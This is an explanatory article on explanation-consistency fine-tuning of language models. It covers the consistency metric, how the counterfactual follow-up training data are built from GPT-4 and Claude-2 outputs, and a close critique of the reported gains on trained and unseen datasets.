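# Explanation-consistency fine-tuning of language models on counterfactual follow-up questions

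## What an explanation implies about a model's other answers

Explanation-consistency fine-tuning (EC-finetuning) trains a language model so that its explanation for one answer fits its answers to related questions. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example in which a user asks a model whether sparrows can fly. The model says yes and explains that all birds can fly. The user then asks whether penguins can fly, and the model says no. Both answers are correct, but the explanation is false, and anyone who relied on it would have expected the model to say that penguins can fly.

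A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, after training on a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on chosen examples, which makes the model's output more like them. A model can answer first and then write a justification, called a post-hoc explanation, or it can write out reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought. Both kinds of explanation are generated text, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation behind the answer.

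The penguin question is a follow-up question, a new question whose answer a reader should be able to infer from the explanation. Much of the literature calls this a counterfactual question. Follow-ups matter because people mostly want an explanation to help them predict answers they have not seen yet. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call the picture of the model that a reader forms this way a mental model, and point out that a wrong one can lead to misuse and overtrust. An explanation can mislead even when the model's answers are correct. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do, then correctly denying that starfish swim. The explanation would have led a user to expect the opposite answer about starfish.

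### The consistency score

Chen, Zhong and colleagues turned this idea into a number. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer. A language model reads the explanation and writes a batch of follow-up questions. Then a simulator, which can be a person or another language model, reads the original question, answer and explanation, and predicts what the model under study will answer to each follow-up, or declares that the explanation does not settle the matter. Last, the model under study answers the follow-ups itself. Consistency is the share of settled follow-ups on which prediction and answer agree:

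$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

$C^*$ is the set of follow-ups whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation, $h(x')$ is the inferred answer to follow-up $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the fraction of follow-ups in $C^*$ on which they agree. Chen, Zhong and colleagues named this quantity simulation precision. Chen, Singh and colleagues adopted it and called it consistency.

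Suppose the sparrow explanation, "all birds can fly", yields ten follow-ups. Two ask whether sparrows migrate and whether bats can fly. The explanation settles neither, because it doesn't cover migration and bats are not birds, so both are excluded from the score. The other eight ask whether eagles, gulls, owls, pigeons, robins, swallows, penguins and ostriches can fly. The reader infers yes for all eight, but the model answers yes for the first six and no for penguins and ostriches. Six matches out of eight give a consistency of 0.75. Counting the two unsettled questions as failures would lower it to 0.6. In the actual experiments on yes/no questions, simulators judged only 58.7% of the generated follow-ups to be settled, and the rest were excluded.

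Annotators disagreed about when an explanation settles the answer to another question. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others objected that it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. To reduce such disputes, Chen, Zhong and colleagues told annotators to treat the task as logical entailment and to predict an answer only where the explanation implies one.

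Readers also have to stick to the explanation when it is false. If a model has claimed that an elephant weighs about one pound, readers should predict that it will say an elephant can't defeat a tiger. Readers fill gaps in the explanation with their own knowledge. If the model says that omnivores can use chopsticks, they infer that it will say pigs can too, because they know that pigs are omnivores. A model that got this fact about pigs wrong could answer no without contradicting itself, but the score would still count the answer as a mismatch. Chen, Zhong and colleagues accepted this, arguing that probing a model's background knowledge for every follow-up would take too long.

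The study paired this score with a second one, generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the follow-up questions that an explanation settles. "Humans do not consume meat" applies to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it has higher generality. The two scores were unrelated, with correlations within 0.05 of zero on both tasks.

### What the 2023 study found

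The first task was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several unstated steps of factual reasoning. The second was Stanford Human Preference (SHP), where the model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. Each explanation had ten follow-up questions on StrategyQA and six on SHP.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues recruited simulators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and admitted only workers who got at least 9 of 11 test questions right. Three workers judged each follow-up. Their agreement was moderate on StrategyQA (a Cohen's kappa of 0.504, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and poor on SHP (0.265). GPT-4 agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.486 on StrategyQA and 0.296 on SHP. The study therefore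 used people as simulators for all of StrategyQA and GPT-4 for SHP, which makes the StrategyQA figures more reliable.

As a check that the score can tell good explanations from bad, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and forced it to justify the wrong answer instead. Consistency fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The main results, in percent, were these:

| Model and kind of explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
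|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9 | 91.5 |

On StrategyQA, a careful reader of the explanations predicted about four answers in five correctly, where a coin toss would get half right. Chen, Zhong and colleagues called this low. In the 2024 version of their paper, they also tested people, who were well ahead of the models but not perfectly consistent. People wrote explanations for their own answers and then answered follow-ups, and their consistency was 91.5%, against 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions.

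The researchers found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. They had expected chains of thought to do better, since the model answers after writing its reasoning and with that reasoning in its context. Averaged over the two models, post-hoc explanations scored about one point higher on StrategyQA and about one point lower on SHP (the paper's table shows this, but its text mistakenly reverses the two results). Consistency was about nine points higher on SHP than on StrategyQA, even though the models were less accurate on SHP (66.7%, compared with 75.9% on StrategyQA).

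The finding most relevant to training is that an explanation's plausibility, meaning how correct and coherent it seems to a human reader, had almost no correlation with its consistency. For each question, people rated the plausibility of four explanations (two models, two orders), and the average correlation between these ratings and the consistency scores was 0.012. Two people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388, so sloppy rating cannot account for this. If the finding holds, training a model on human approval, as developers do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, will make explanations more pleasing without making them better guides to the model's behaviour. The exact size of the correlation calls for some caution, because only about six of the ten follow-ups survive for each explanation, and such coarse consistency scores pull correlations towards zero. The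 first version of the paper claimed that noise in neither measure could explain the result, but the 2024 version claims this only for plausibility.

All of these figures describe models from 2023 and are out of date for current systems. Two studies from 2026 partly update them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped a separate model predict behaviour for every model it evaluated. It measured the gain over having no explanation, which is a different quantity from the percentages above, so it does not show that consistency has risen. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, again found no clear advantage for chains of thought over post-hoc explanations. With the weaker of their two language-model judges, chains of thought raised prediction accuracy by 0.302 on average and post-hoc explanations by 0.315. With the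 stronger judge, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156. However, two of the three models they explained were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this newer evidence is partly about the same old models.

### Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness

A third property is easy to confuse with these two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. A judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

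The main example used by Chen, Zhong and colleagues shows that a plausible explanation can be inconsistent with a model's other answers. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork for religious reasons. This explanation is plausible because the background facts are right and the conclusion follows from them. Any reader would then predict that GPT-4 would also answer yes when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered no, which is inconsistent with its explanation.

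We can't tell from the two answers whether the explanation was faithful, because two different processes could have produced the same transcript. The religious rule may have driven the answer about the BLT, and the model then failed to apply it to pork belly. Or something else may have produced the first answer, and the model gave the rule afterwards as a plausible justification.

Researchers disagree about how closely consistency and faithfulness are related. Chen, Zhong and colleagues treat people's ability to predict a model's behavior from its explanations as a special case of faithfulness. Some months later, Chen, Singh and colleagues, with the same first author, list consistency and faithfulness as orthogonal. Both positions have some merit. In one working definition that Jacovi and Goldberg draw from earlier research, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions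 from the model's own. Under that definition, each mismatch is evidence against faithfulness.

A match between what an explanation implies and how the model answers other questions proves much less than a mismatch does. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each output by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Conversely, a printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no human reader could predict anything from it.

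Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests that claim to measure faithfulness directly only compare a model's outputs with one another, and should be called self-consistency tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, and would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

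### Two ways to raise the score

A model that scores 0.75 on the sparrow example can reach 1 in two ways. One is an explanation-side change, in which the explanation changes to fit the answers. The model now explains that sparrows can fly because nearly all birds can, with exceptions including penguins and ostriches. The reader infers "no" for those two and "yes" for the other six. These inferences match the model's unchanged answers on all eight follow-ups, and the reader has learned something true about both birds and the model.

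In an answer-side change, the model's answers change to fit its explanation. The model still explains that all birds can fly, but it now answers that penguins and ostriches can fly too. All eight answers again match the reader's predictions, but two that were correct are now false. When the explanation's general claim is true, this kind of change helps because it corrects answers that contradict the claim. For example, if GPT-4 applied its own rule about pork to pork belly, it would be more consistent and, most likely, more accurate.

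The model could also change its explanation to say merely that sparrows are songbirds and songbirds can fly. This implies answers only to the follow-ups about robins and swallows. The model's answers match on both, so its consistency is 1, even though this explanation is far less informative than the one about exceptions. Consistency alone does not reflect that difference, though generality would if the two remaining questions were more alike than the original eight.

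EC-finetuning can make a model more consistent by changing its answers or its explanations. Its training examples keep the first explanation fixed and supply follow-up answers that agree with it. This teaches the model to fit its answers to its explanations, even if the result is false, as in the example Chen, Singh and colleagues give, "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". But the fine-tuned model also writes its own explanations, and these can change too. Before training, their model answered a question about a fourth season of *The Flash* by claiming that shows typically end after three seasons, a rule that predicted none of its other answers. After fine-tuning, it gave a more precise explanation. On a question about the release order of two Marvel films, the explanation stayed essentially the same, but the answers to related questions changed.

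## How explanation-consistency fine-tuning builds its data and trains the model

EC-finetuning is mostly a method for generating training examples. Chen, Singh and colleagues start with a question and an explanation, have one language model write related questions, have a second answer them consistently with the explanation, and fine-tune a third on the results. In their main experiments, GPT-4 wrote the questions and Claude-2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, wrote the answers. They trained LLaMA-2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The method doesn't depend on these three models, which are now old.

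The researchers split the writing between two models because earlier work had found that language models favour their own outputs. They don't say how this would cause problems here. Presumably GPT-4 would accept its own questions as answerable too readily, since the second step includes checking whether they are.

### Ten questions from one explanation

The paper prints its prompts only for StrategyQA, the yes/no dataset from the 2023 study. GPT-4 has to read a "starter" question and its answer, then write a follow-up question that can be answered from the starter material and makes sense to someone who has never seen it. Seven worked examples follow these instructions, because language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt.

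In one demonstration, the starter question is whether an Asian black bear can use chopsticks. The starter answer is that Asian black bears are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks. The follow-up is whether pigs can use chopsticks, and the demonstration includes the reasoning that makes it answerable: omnivores can use chopsticks and pigs are omnivores, so the answer is yes. After seven demonstrations, GPT-4 gets a new question and explanation and must write ten yes/no follow-ups without answers.

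Each follow-up question has to make sense on its own because it becomes a separate training example. LLaMA-2 is trained on "Can pigs use chopsticks?" with no mention of bears, so a question like "What about pigs?" would be too vague to use.

Chen, Singh and colleagues also trained on two medical datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, with demonstrations drawn from each. They made two versions of MedQA that differ in their follow-up questions. The follow-ups in MedQA-Sim concern diagnosis and treatment, much like the original exam questions, while those in MedQA-Diff concern medical facts derived from the originals. The paper therefore counts four training datasets, built from three question sets.

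### Answers that have to follow the explanation

Claude-2 then takes the follow-ups one at a time, with the starter question and explanation in its prompt. It first judges whether that material directly helps in choosing a single answer. If so, it writes out the reasoning and ends with yes or no; otherwise, it ends with "unknown". The prompt contains ten demonstrations, seven ending in yes or no and three in "unknown".

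The pig question appears again among the seven, with the model answer "Pigs are omnivores. Omnivores can use chopsticks. So the answer is yes." Only the middle sentence comes from the explanation about bears. Claude-2 has to supply the fact about pigs itself, just as human readers did in the 2023 study.

Omnivores can't use chopsticks, and without further instruction a capable model would probably answer accordingly. Its answer about pigs would then contradict the explanation about bears, which is the kind of inconsistency the method is meant to remove. The prompt therefore includes an instruction for Claude-2 to stick to the starter question and answer (QA) "even if the reasoning or claims in the starter QA are wrong". This keeps the examples consistent with one another, but it also puts false statements into the training text, which may reduce accuracy.

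The wording comes from the earlier study by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), which presented the same bear explanation as a robot's answer and had a language model guess what the robot would answer next. Their demonstration includes the remark that the robot was wrong about omnivores and will likely make the same mistake about pigs. The EC-finetuning prompt omits both the robot and the remark that the claim is wrong, so the predicted mistake becomes a plain assertion that LLaMA-2 learns to produce as its own answer.

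Another instruction tells Claude-2 not to mention "the starter QA" in a yes or no answer. LLaMA-2's input never includes the starter alongside the follow-up, so a phrase like "according to the starter QA" would refer to nothing.

Many of the demonstrations rest on more sensible premises. In one, the explanation is that the US military does not allow psychiatric patients to join and that the Air Force is a branch of the military. The follow-up question is about the Army, and the answer applies the same rule. Such examples teach LLaMA-2 to apply a rule from one case to another without also teaching it anything absurd.

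### Marco Rubio and the "unknown" items

One of the three "unknown" demonstrations starts with the question of whether the American politician Marco Rubio has a close relationship with Allah. The explanation is that Rubio is a Christian and that Christians do not have a close relationship with Allah. The follow-up question is whether Barack Obama is a Christian. The right response is "unknown" because the explanation contains nothing about Obama's religion, even though Claude-2 surely has information about it.

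Claude-2 was free to use what it knew about pigs in the pig example because the explanation supplied the rule, and background knowledge connected pigs to it. In the Obama example, background knowledge would have to supply the entire answer. If the follow-up had been whether Obama has a close relationship with Allah, the explanation that Obama is a Christian would have been enough to answer no.

GPT-4 was told to write answerable questions, but the check is still necessary. In the live item at the end of the printed prompt, the question is whether the Octagon, the mixed martial arts enclosure, is considerably smaller than the Roman Colosseum. The explanation describes both as enclosed and gives some crowd figures, but no dimensions. In the 2023 study, readers could infer an answer from the explanation for only 56.1% of GPT-4's StrategyQA follow-ups. If that rate held here, each batch of ten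 would yield five or six usable questions.

Neither version of the paper states what happened to the "unknown" items, but the code, listed as a public repository on the first author's GitHub profile (yandachen), may show it. The researchers most likely discarded these items, since the consistency score leaves out follow-ups that the explanation doesn't settle. The items would also make strange training examples. The demonstrated reply to the Obama question is that the starter QA lacks the information, so training on it would teach LLaMA-2 to answer a simple question about Obama by referring to a text it hadn't been shown.

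If the researchers did drop these items, the training data are weighted towards explanations that bear on other questions. In another "unknown" demonstration, the explanation is that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar, so citrus can grow there. This explains almost nothing, and it doesn't settle whether palm trees can grow there. Explanations like this would contribute few follow-ups to the data, while one with a reusable rule or fact could contribute up to ten.

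### The loss and the training settings

At this point the data consist of questions, each with a short explanation and an answer. Chen, Singh and colleagues fine-tune LLaMA-2 on them in the ordinary way. They print no formula, but the standard loss for this kind of training is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,\,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t}\big)$$

$D$ is the set of training examples, each with a question $q$ and the text $y$ written for it, which gives an explanation and then a yes or no. The text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. $p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that token given the question and the tokens before it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which makes the written text more probable. A token adds 2.30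 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

The consistency comes entirely from the data, in which Claude-2 wrote each answer to agree with a starting explanation. The loss formula includes no reward or consistency score. Training does not compare LLaMA-2's explanations with its answers, and the loss does not depend on whether two examples came from the same explanation.

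Chen, Zhong and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that developers could instead optimise the score directly, through self-training or reinforcement learning, with a language model in the reader's place. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao, 2025) more directly targets a different kind of consistency, which is how far an explanation supports the prediction it accompanies. It uses direct preference optimisation, in which a model trains on pairs of outputs and learns to favour the better one. EC-finetuning trains the model to imitate a text, without a worse output for comparison.

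The COLING version of the paper gives the training settings in an appendix. The researchers updated all 13 billion parameters rather than training only a small added part, which takes less computation. They trained on four A100 graphics processors with 16 examples per update, using AdamW, a common algorithm that scales the size of each update separately for every parameter. They tried three values for the learning rate, which sets the overall size of the updates: 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001.

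They chose whichever of the three learning rates gave the lowest perplexity on the explanations and answers for held-out questions. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. So this choice also depended on how well LLaMA-2 predicted the written explanations and answers, and the selected rate may not be the one that makes the model most consistent.

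The datasets were small by the standards of language-model training:

| Dataset | Training | Held-out | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 1,400 | 100 | 790 |
| MedQA | 2,498 | 100 | 600 |
| MedMCQA | 2,500 | 100 | 600 |

Seven more datasets were used only for testing, with 500 questions each except PubMedQA, which had 445. The training figures appear to count only the original questions, before GPT-4 added any. With ten follow-ups for each of its 1,400 questions, StrategyQA would produce 14,000 new ones, of which about 7,900 would remain at the 2023 rate. This is a rough guess, because the paper doesn't report how many synthetic examples there were or how many times the model trained on them.

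For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a baseline model on the same mix of tasks without the added follow-ups. This suggests that the EC-finetuned model was trained on the original examples as well as the new ones, though they don't say so outright. If it was, it was also trained on more text than the baseline, but readers can't work out how much more.

### Whose answers go where

It would be easy to assume that EC-finetuning catches the model contradicting itself and corrects it. The penguin example encourages this reading, but the training data contain no record of such contradictions. LLaMA-2's own answers to the follow-ups appear only in testing:

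| Text | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting explanation | Author not stated | LLaMA-2 |
| Follow-up questions | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Answers that fit the explanation | Claude-2, as text to imitate | Claude-2, as predictions |
| Free answers to the follow-ups | None | LLaMA-2, for comparison with the predictions |

A free answer is one that a model gives without being told to agree with an earlier explanation. When Claude-2 writes that penguins can fly, nobody has checked LLaMA-2's free answer to the same question. The examples will therefore include some questions on which LLaMA-2 already agreed with the explanation and others on which it didn't, and the procedure treats both alike. Skipping this check makes the data easy to produce, because the researchers can generate all of it before running LLaMA-2.

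LLaMA-2 may not have written even the starting explanations. Chen, Singh and colleagues describe them as examples in a dataset and don't say whether people or a language model wrote them. The explanation about bears appeared as a robot's answer in the 2023 prompts, which suggests that a model wrote at least some of them. If LLaMA-2 wrote none of them, the main training set contains nothing it wrote, and the method teaches it to be consistent using another writer's examples.

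The researchers also tried a version in which LLaMA-2 wrote the synthetic data itself. Its answers were still constructed rather than free, because the prompt included the starting explanation and told the model to agree with it. Without that prompt, the same model might well have answered no to the question about pigs and chopsticks.

In testing the free answers finally matter, because the consistency score compares them with the predictions that Claude-2 makes as the simulator. The paper illustrates this with a medical question, whether profound hypotension (very low blood pressure) can starve the heart muscle of oxygen. The model says yes and explains that hypotension means a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg. A reader would expect it to say that a patient at 50 mmHg could be affected. In the illustration, the model without EC-finetuning answers no and the EC-finetuned model answers yes.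 (The same explanation adds that the heart muscle needs at least 20 mmHg to work properly, so a reader could also have gone the other way.)

Later methods use the free answers during training to help determine an explanation's reward. EC-finetuning has no such step, so its training cannot test whether an explanation describes what LLaMA-2 actually does.

### Why both the explanations and the answers can change

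Each text that LLaMA-2 learns to imitate contains an explanation and an answer, so training can affect both. The explanation comes first, so it also influences the answer. Suppose the text for "Can penguins fly?" is "All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So the answer is yes." Before training, LLaMA-2 might give the first two sentences a probability of 1 in 1,000, since it would normally write something else about penguins. Given those sentences, it might then give "yes" a probability of 0.8. With these invented figures, the explanation adds 6.91 to the loss and the answer only 0.22. Training on this example therefore reduces the loss mainly by making the explanation more likely, and the changed answer follows from the explanation.

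The training texts put the explanation before the answer, which makes them chains of thought, so LLaMA-2 can change its answer by changing the reasoning that leads to it. If the answer came first, the model would have to learn "yes" directly, despite whatever it had previously learned about penguins.

Training also affects how LLaMA-2 explains starter questions, because questions aren't labelled as starters or follow-ups. A test question about sparrows looks just like a training question about penguins. Habits the model picks up from the synthetic examples, such as naming a relevant fact and then applying it, will carry over to the explanation that a reader later uses to predict its behaviour.

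The data train the model to fit its follow-up answers to an explanation more than to correct the explanation itself. Because the starting explanation stays fixed, no training example shows how to narrow a claim like "all birds can fly" to allow for penguins. Any improvement in the accuracy of explanations after EC-finetuning is a by-product of imitating many short, fact-based explanations.

Training did change the explanation in the example about *The Flash*. The new one stated that the network had renewed the show for a seventh season, and consistency rose from 0.00 to 0.74. In the example of the two Marvel films, the answers changed instead, and consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95. Before training, LLaMA-2's answers to nearly every follow-up about the films had contradicted the release dates in its own explanation, while random guesses would have matched them about half the time. Chen, Singh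 and colleagues did not look inside the model to see what had changed, and they leave how language models represent consistency in their parameters to future work.

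## Consistency gains on trained and unseen datasets

Chen, Singh and colleagues compared the EC-finetuned LLaMA-2 13B with a baseline given ordinary multitask fine-tuning without the added follow-up questions. This is a more demanding comparison than one with untouched LLaMA-2, because both fine-tuned models have the general benefits of fine-tuning.

The researchers scored both models the same way, on two kinds of follow-up question. A related question is about something else that the explanation bears on, such as the penguin question in the sparrow example. A rephrased question is a paraphrase of the original, such as "Are sparrows able to fly?" They reported results for only related questions on the datasets used in training, and for both kinds on the rest.

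### The four trained datasets

Consistency rose on all four datasets, though by very different amounts. The scores are percentages, and the relative gains follow from them by arithmetic:

| Dataset | Baseline | EC-finetuned | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 83.8 ± 0.6 | 7.8 | 10.3% |
| MedQA-Diff | 60.8 ± 1.1 | 73.1 ± 1.0 | 12.3 | 20.2% |
| MedQA-Sim | 62.0 ± 1.2 | 65.0 ± 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8% |
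| MedMCQA | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 71.3 ± 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.5% |
| Average | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 10.0% |

The paper's headline figure, the 10.0% in the bottom row, is a relative gain (the change divided by the starting value). It matches the average of the four relative gains above it. In percentage points, the average gain is 6.6. Out of 100 follow-up questions, a reader of the baseline's explanations would predict about 33 answers wrongly, compared with about 27 for a reader of the EC-finetuned model's explanations.

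The number after each ± is a standard error, which estimates how much the score would typically change with a different sample of test questions. If the errors of two scores are independent, the error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. For StrategyQA that is $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.9$. The gain of 7.8 points is more than eight times this error, and the gain on MedQA-Diff is also more than eight times its error. The gain on MedMCQA is 2.3 times its error. The gain on MedQA-Sim is only 1.8 times its error, slightly below the factor of two that researchers usually want before ruling out chance.

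These errors probably understate the uncertainty. Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Chen, Singh and colleagues mention no repeated runs, whereas Hase and Potts (2026) ran each experiment in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* five times with different random seeds. A lucky run is unlikely to explain the 12-point gain on MedQA-Diff, but it could matter for gains of about 3 points.

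MedQA-Diff accounts for half of the headline figure. The other three datasets average a relative gain of about 6.5%, or 4.6 points. Chen, Singh and colleagues interpret the large gain on MedQA-Diff as a sign that their method also helps with follow-ups that differ from the original questions. But the gain may instead come from the types of question each model trained on. MedQA-Diff and MedQA-Sim use the same original questions, which are exam questions about diagnosis and treatment, and the baseline trained on these. The follow-ups in MedQA-Diff are about medical facts, and only the EC-finetuned model had trained on questions of that type. In MedQA-Sim, the follow-ups resemble the exam questions, so both models had trained on that type, and the EC-finetuned model's advantage was smaller, at 3 points.

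On StrategyQA, the final score of 83.8% is almost identical to the 83.9% that Chen, Zhong and colleagues reported for GPT-4's post-hoc explanations in 2023. People made the predictions in that study and Claude-2 made them here, and the two sets of follow-up questions came from different explanations, so the scores don't show that the 13-billion-parameter model has caught up with GPT-4.

### The seven unseen datasets

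The remaining datasets were not used in training. BoolQ, Natural Questions (NQ) and MS-Marco contain questions people typed into search engines. OpenBookQA (OBQA) and ARC-Easy contain school-level science questions, MMLU-Medical comes from a broad collection of exam questions, and PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of biomedical research.

| Dataset | Related, baseline | Related, EC | Gain | Rephrased, baseline | Rephrased, EC | Gain |
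|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72.2 ± 0.9 | 75.1 ± 1.1 | 2.9 | 73.9 ± 1.1 | 72.3 ± 1.3 | −1.6 |
| NQ | 73.1 ± 1.0 | 76.1 ± 1.1 | 3.0 | 74.0 ± 1.1 | 74.2 ± 1.2 | 0.2 |
| MS-Marco | 79.0 ± 0.9 | 81.7 ± 1.0 | 2.7 | 72.2 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 1.2 | 5.4 |
| OBQA | 77.4 ± 0.9 | 80.3 ± 0.9 | 2.9 | 74.5 ± 1.1 | 74.6 ± 1.2 | 0.1 |
| MMLU-Medical | 73.7 ± 0.9 | 77.4 ± 1.0 | 3.7 | 73.9 ± 1.1 | 80.0 ± 1.1 | 6.1 |
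| PubMedQA | 79.5 ± 0.9 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 4.5 | 70.2 ± 1.3 | 81.9 ± 1.2 | 11.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.5 ± 0.8 | 80.7 ± 0.9 | 3.2 | 77.1 ± 1.1 | 79.0 ± 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Average | 76.1 | 79.4 | 3.3 | 73.7 | 77.1 | 3.4 |

The second headline figure is a relative gain of 4.5% on unseen data. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure can be reconstructed from the table. The seven relative gains average 4.3% on related questions and 4.7% on rephrased ones, and the mean of those averages is 4.5%. Measured in points, the gain on unseen data is about half the gain on the trained datasets.

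Consistency on related questions improved on all seven datasets, by between 2.7 and 4.5 points, and each gain is at least twice its standard error. If EC-finetuning had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all seven rising would be 1 in 128. That calculation assumes the datasets are independent, but they aren't quite, because the same two models were tested on all of them. Still, this result is the best evidence in the paper that the effect carries over to new data.

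Chen, Singh and colleagues report in their table that consistency on BoolQ's rephrased questions fell from 73.9% to 72.3%, although they state that every dataset improved on both types of follow-up question. The fall is smaller than its standard error, so it is not evidence that EC-finetuning did harm on BoolQ. The gains of 0.1 and 0.2 points on OBQA and NQ are also indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the average gain on rephrased questions comes from PubMedQA, MMLU-Medical and MS-Marco, and the average across the other four datasets is less than 0.2 points.

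The average gain of 3.4 points therefore describes none of the seven datasets well. Someone applying the method to a new dataset could reasonably expect a gain of about 3 points on related questions. For paraphrases, the results in the table are consistent with anything from no change to a large gain.

A high score also means different things for the two kinds of question. When a follow-up only paraphrases the original, a reader will normally predict the answer the model just gave, whatever the explanation contains. The score then mostly measures whether the model repeats its answer when the wording changes. A model that answered yes to everything would do very well. On PubMedQA, the rephrased score rose by 11.7 points while accuracy rose by less than 2, so the EC-finetuned model's answers became much more stable but not much more accurate. The paper doesn't report how often each model answered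 yes, which would help to show whether a drift towards one answer contributed to the gain.

### Which answers the gains came from

Chen, Singh and colleagues also split the unseen questions by whether the model had answered the original question correctly. The relative increase in consistency was 5.7% when the answer was right but only 1.2% when it was wrong. They suggest that the questions the model got wrong were often beyond its abilities, so it made up inconsistent material about them. Another possibility is that wrong answers more often come with false explanations. To be consistent with a false explanation, the model has to give more false answers, even though it may have learned the correct ones elsewhere.

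EC-finetuning gives little help to someone who reads an explanation to predict which other mistakes the model will make. The improvement is smallest in this case, even though it is where users need it most.

The two versions of the paper attach the same numbers to different datasets when they break down the consistency gains. For OBQA, the January 2024 version lists gains of 4.9% on correct answers and 1.6% on incorrect ones, while the published version lists 5.5% and 5.1%. In the main results, the overall gain on OBQA's related questions is 3.7%, which is between the two January figures but below both published ones. The January labels are therefore probably right, and the published ones look like a copying error. Under the January labels, consistency on incorrect answers fell by 5.6% on NQ and 2.8% on MS-Marco, and rose by 6.5% on MMLU-Medical.

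### How new the unseen datasets are

"Unseen" means only that the model had not trained on these datasets, so their subjects and question formats could still be familiar. Chen, Singh and colleagues label each dataset with a domain and the skills it requires, and only three of the seven have a label that the training datasets lack. ARC-Easy adds science as a domain, OBQA adds commonsense reasoning and PubMedQA adds quantitative reasoning. StrategyQA and the medical training sets already cover all the labels for BoolQ, NQ, MS-Marco and MMLU-Medical.

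On related questions, the gains averaged 3.5 points on the three datasets with something new and 3.1 points on the other four. This suggests that the model learned something general, although three datasets is a small sample and PubMedQA has the largest gain among them.

Consistency improved more on the unseen medical datasets than on the other unseen datasets. Three of the four training sets are medical, as are two of the seven unseen sets. On related questions, the two unseen medical sets gained 4.1 points on average and the other five gained 2.9. On rephrased questions, the gap was much wider, with gains of 8.9 points for the medical sets and 1.2 for the rest. Much of the apparent transfer to rephrased questions could therefore come from the extra medical training text.

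The researchers converted all seven datasets to a yes/no format to make the evaluation cleaner. StrategyQA already has that format, so the EC-finetuned model had trained on many yes/no follow-ups. The conversion removes a normal difference between the datasets, since ARC-Easy and OBQA are originally multiple-choice and NQ asks for short free-text answers. The evaluation did not test whether a model's explanations would predict what it writes in a longer, open-ended reply.

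GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions for both training and testing, using a similar procedure, so even questions about an unfamiliar subject had a familiar style. The baseline's training included no GPT-4 follow-ups. Testing on follow-ups written by people would show whether this familiarity accounts for some of the 3.3 points.

### A changed explanation and a changed answer

The paper gives two examples: the one about *The Flash* shows a change in the explanation, and the one about a pair of Marvel films shows a change in the answer. Both use the fine-tuned baseline for comparison rather than LLaMA-2 as Meta released it.

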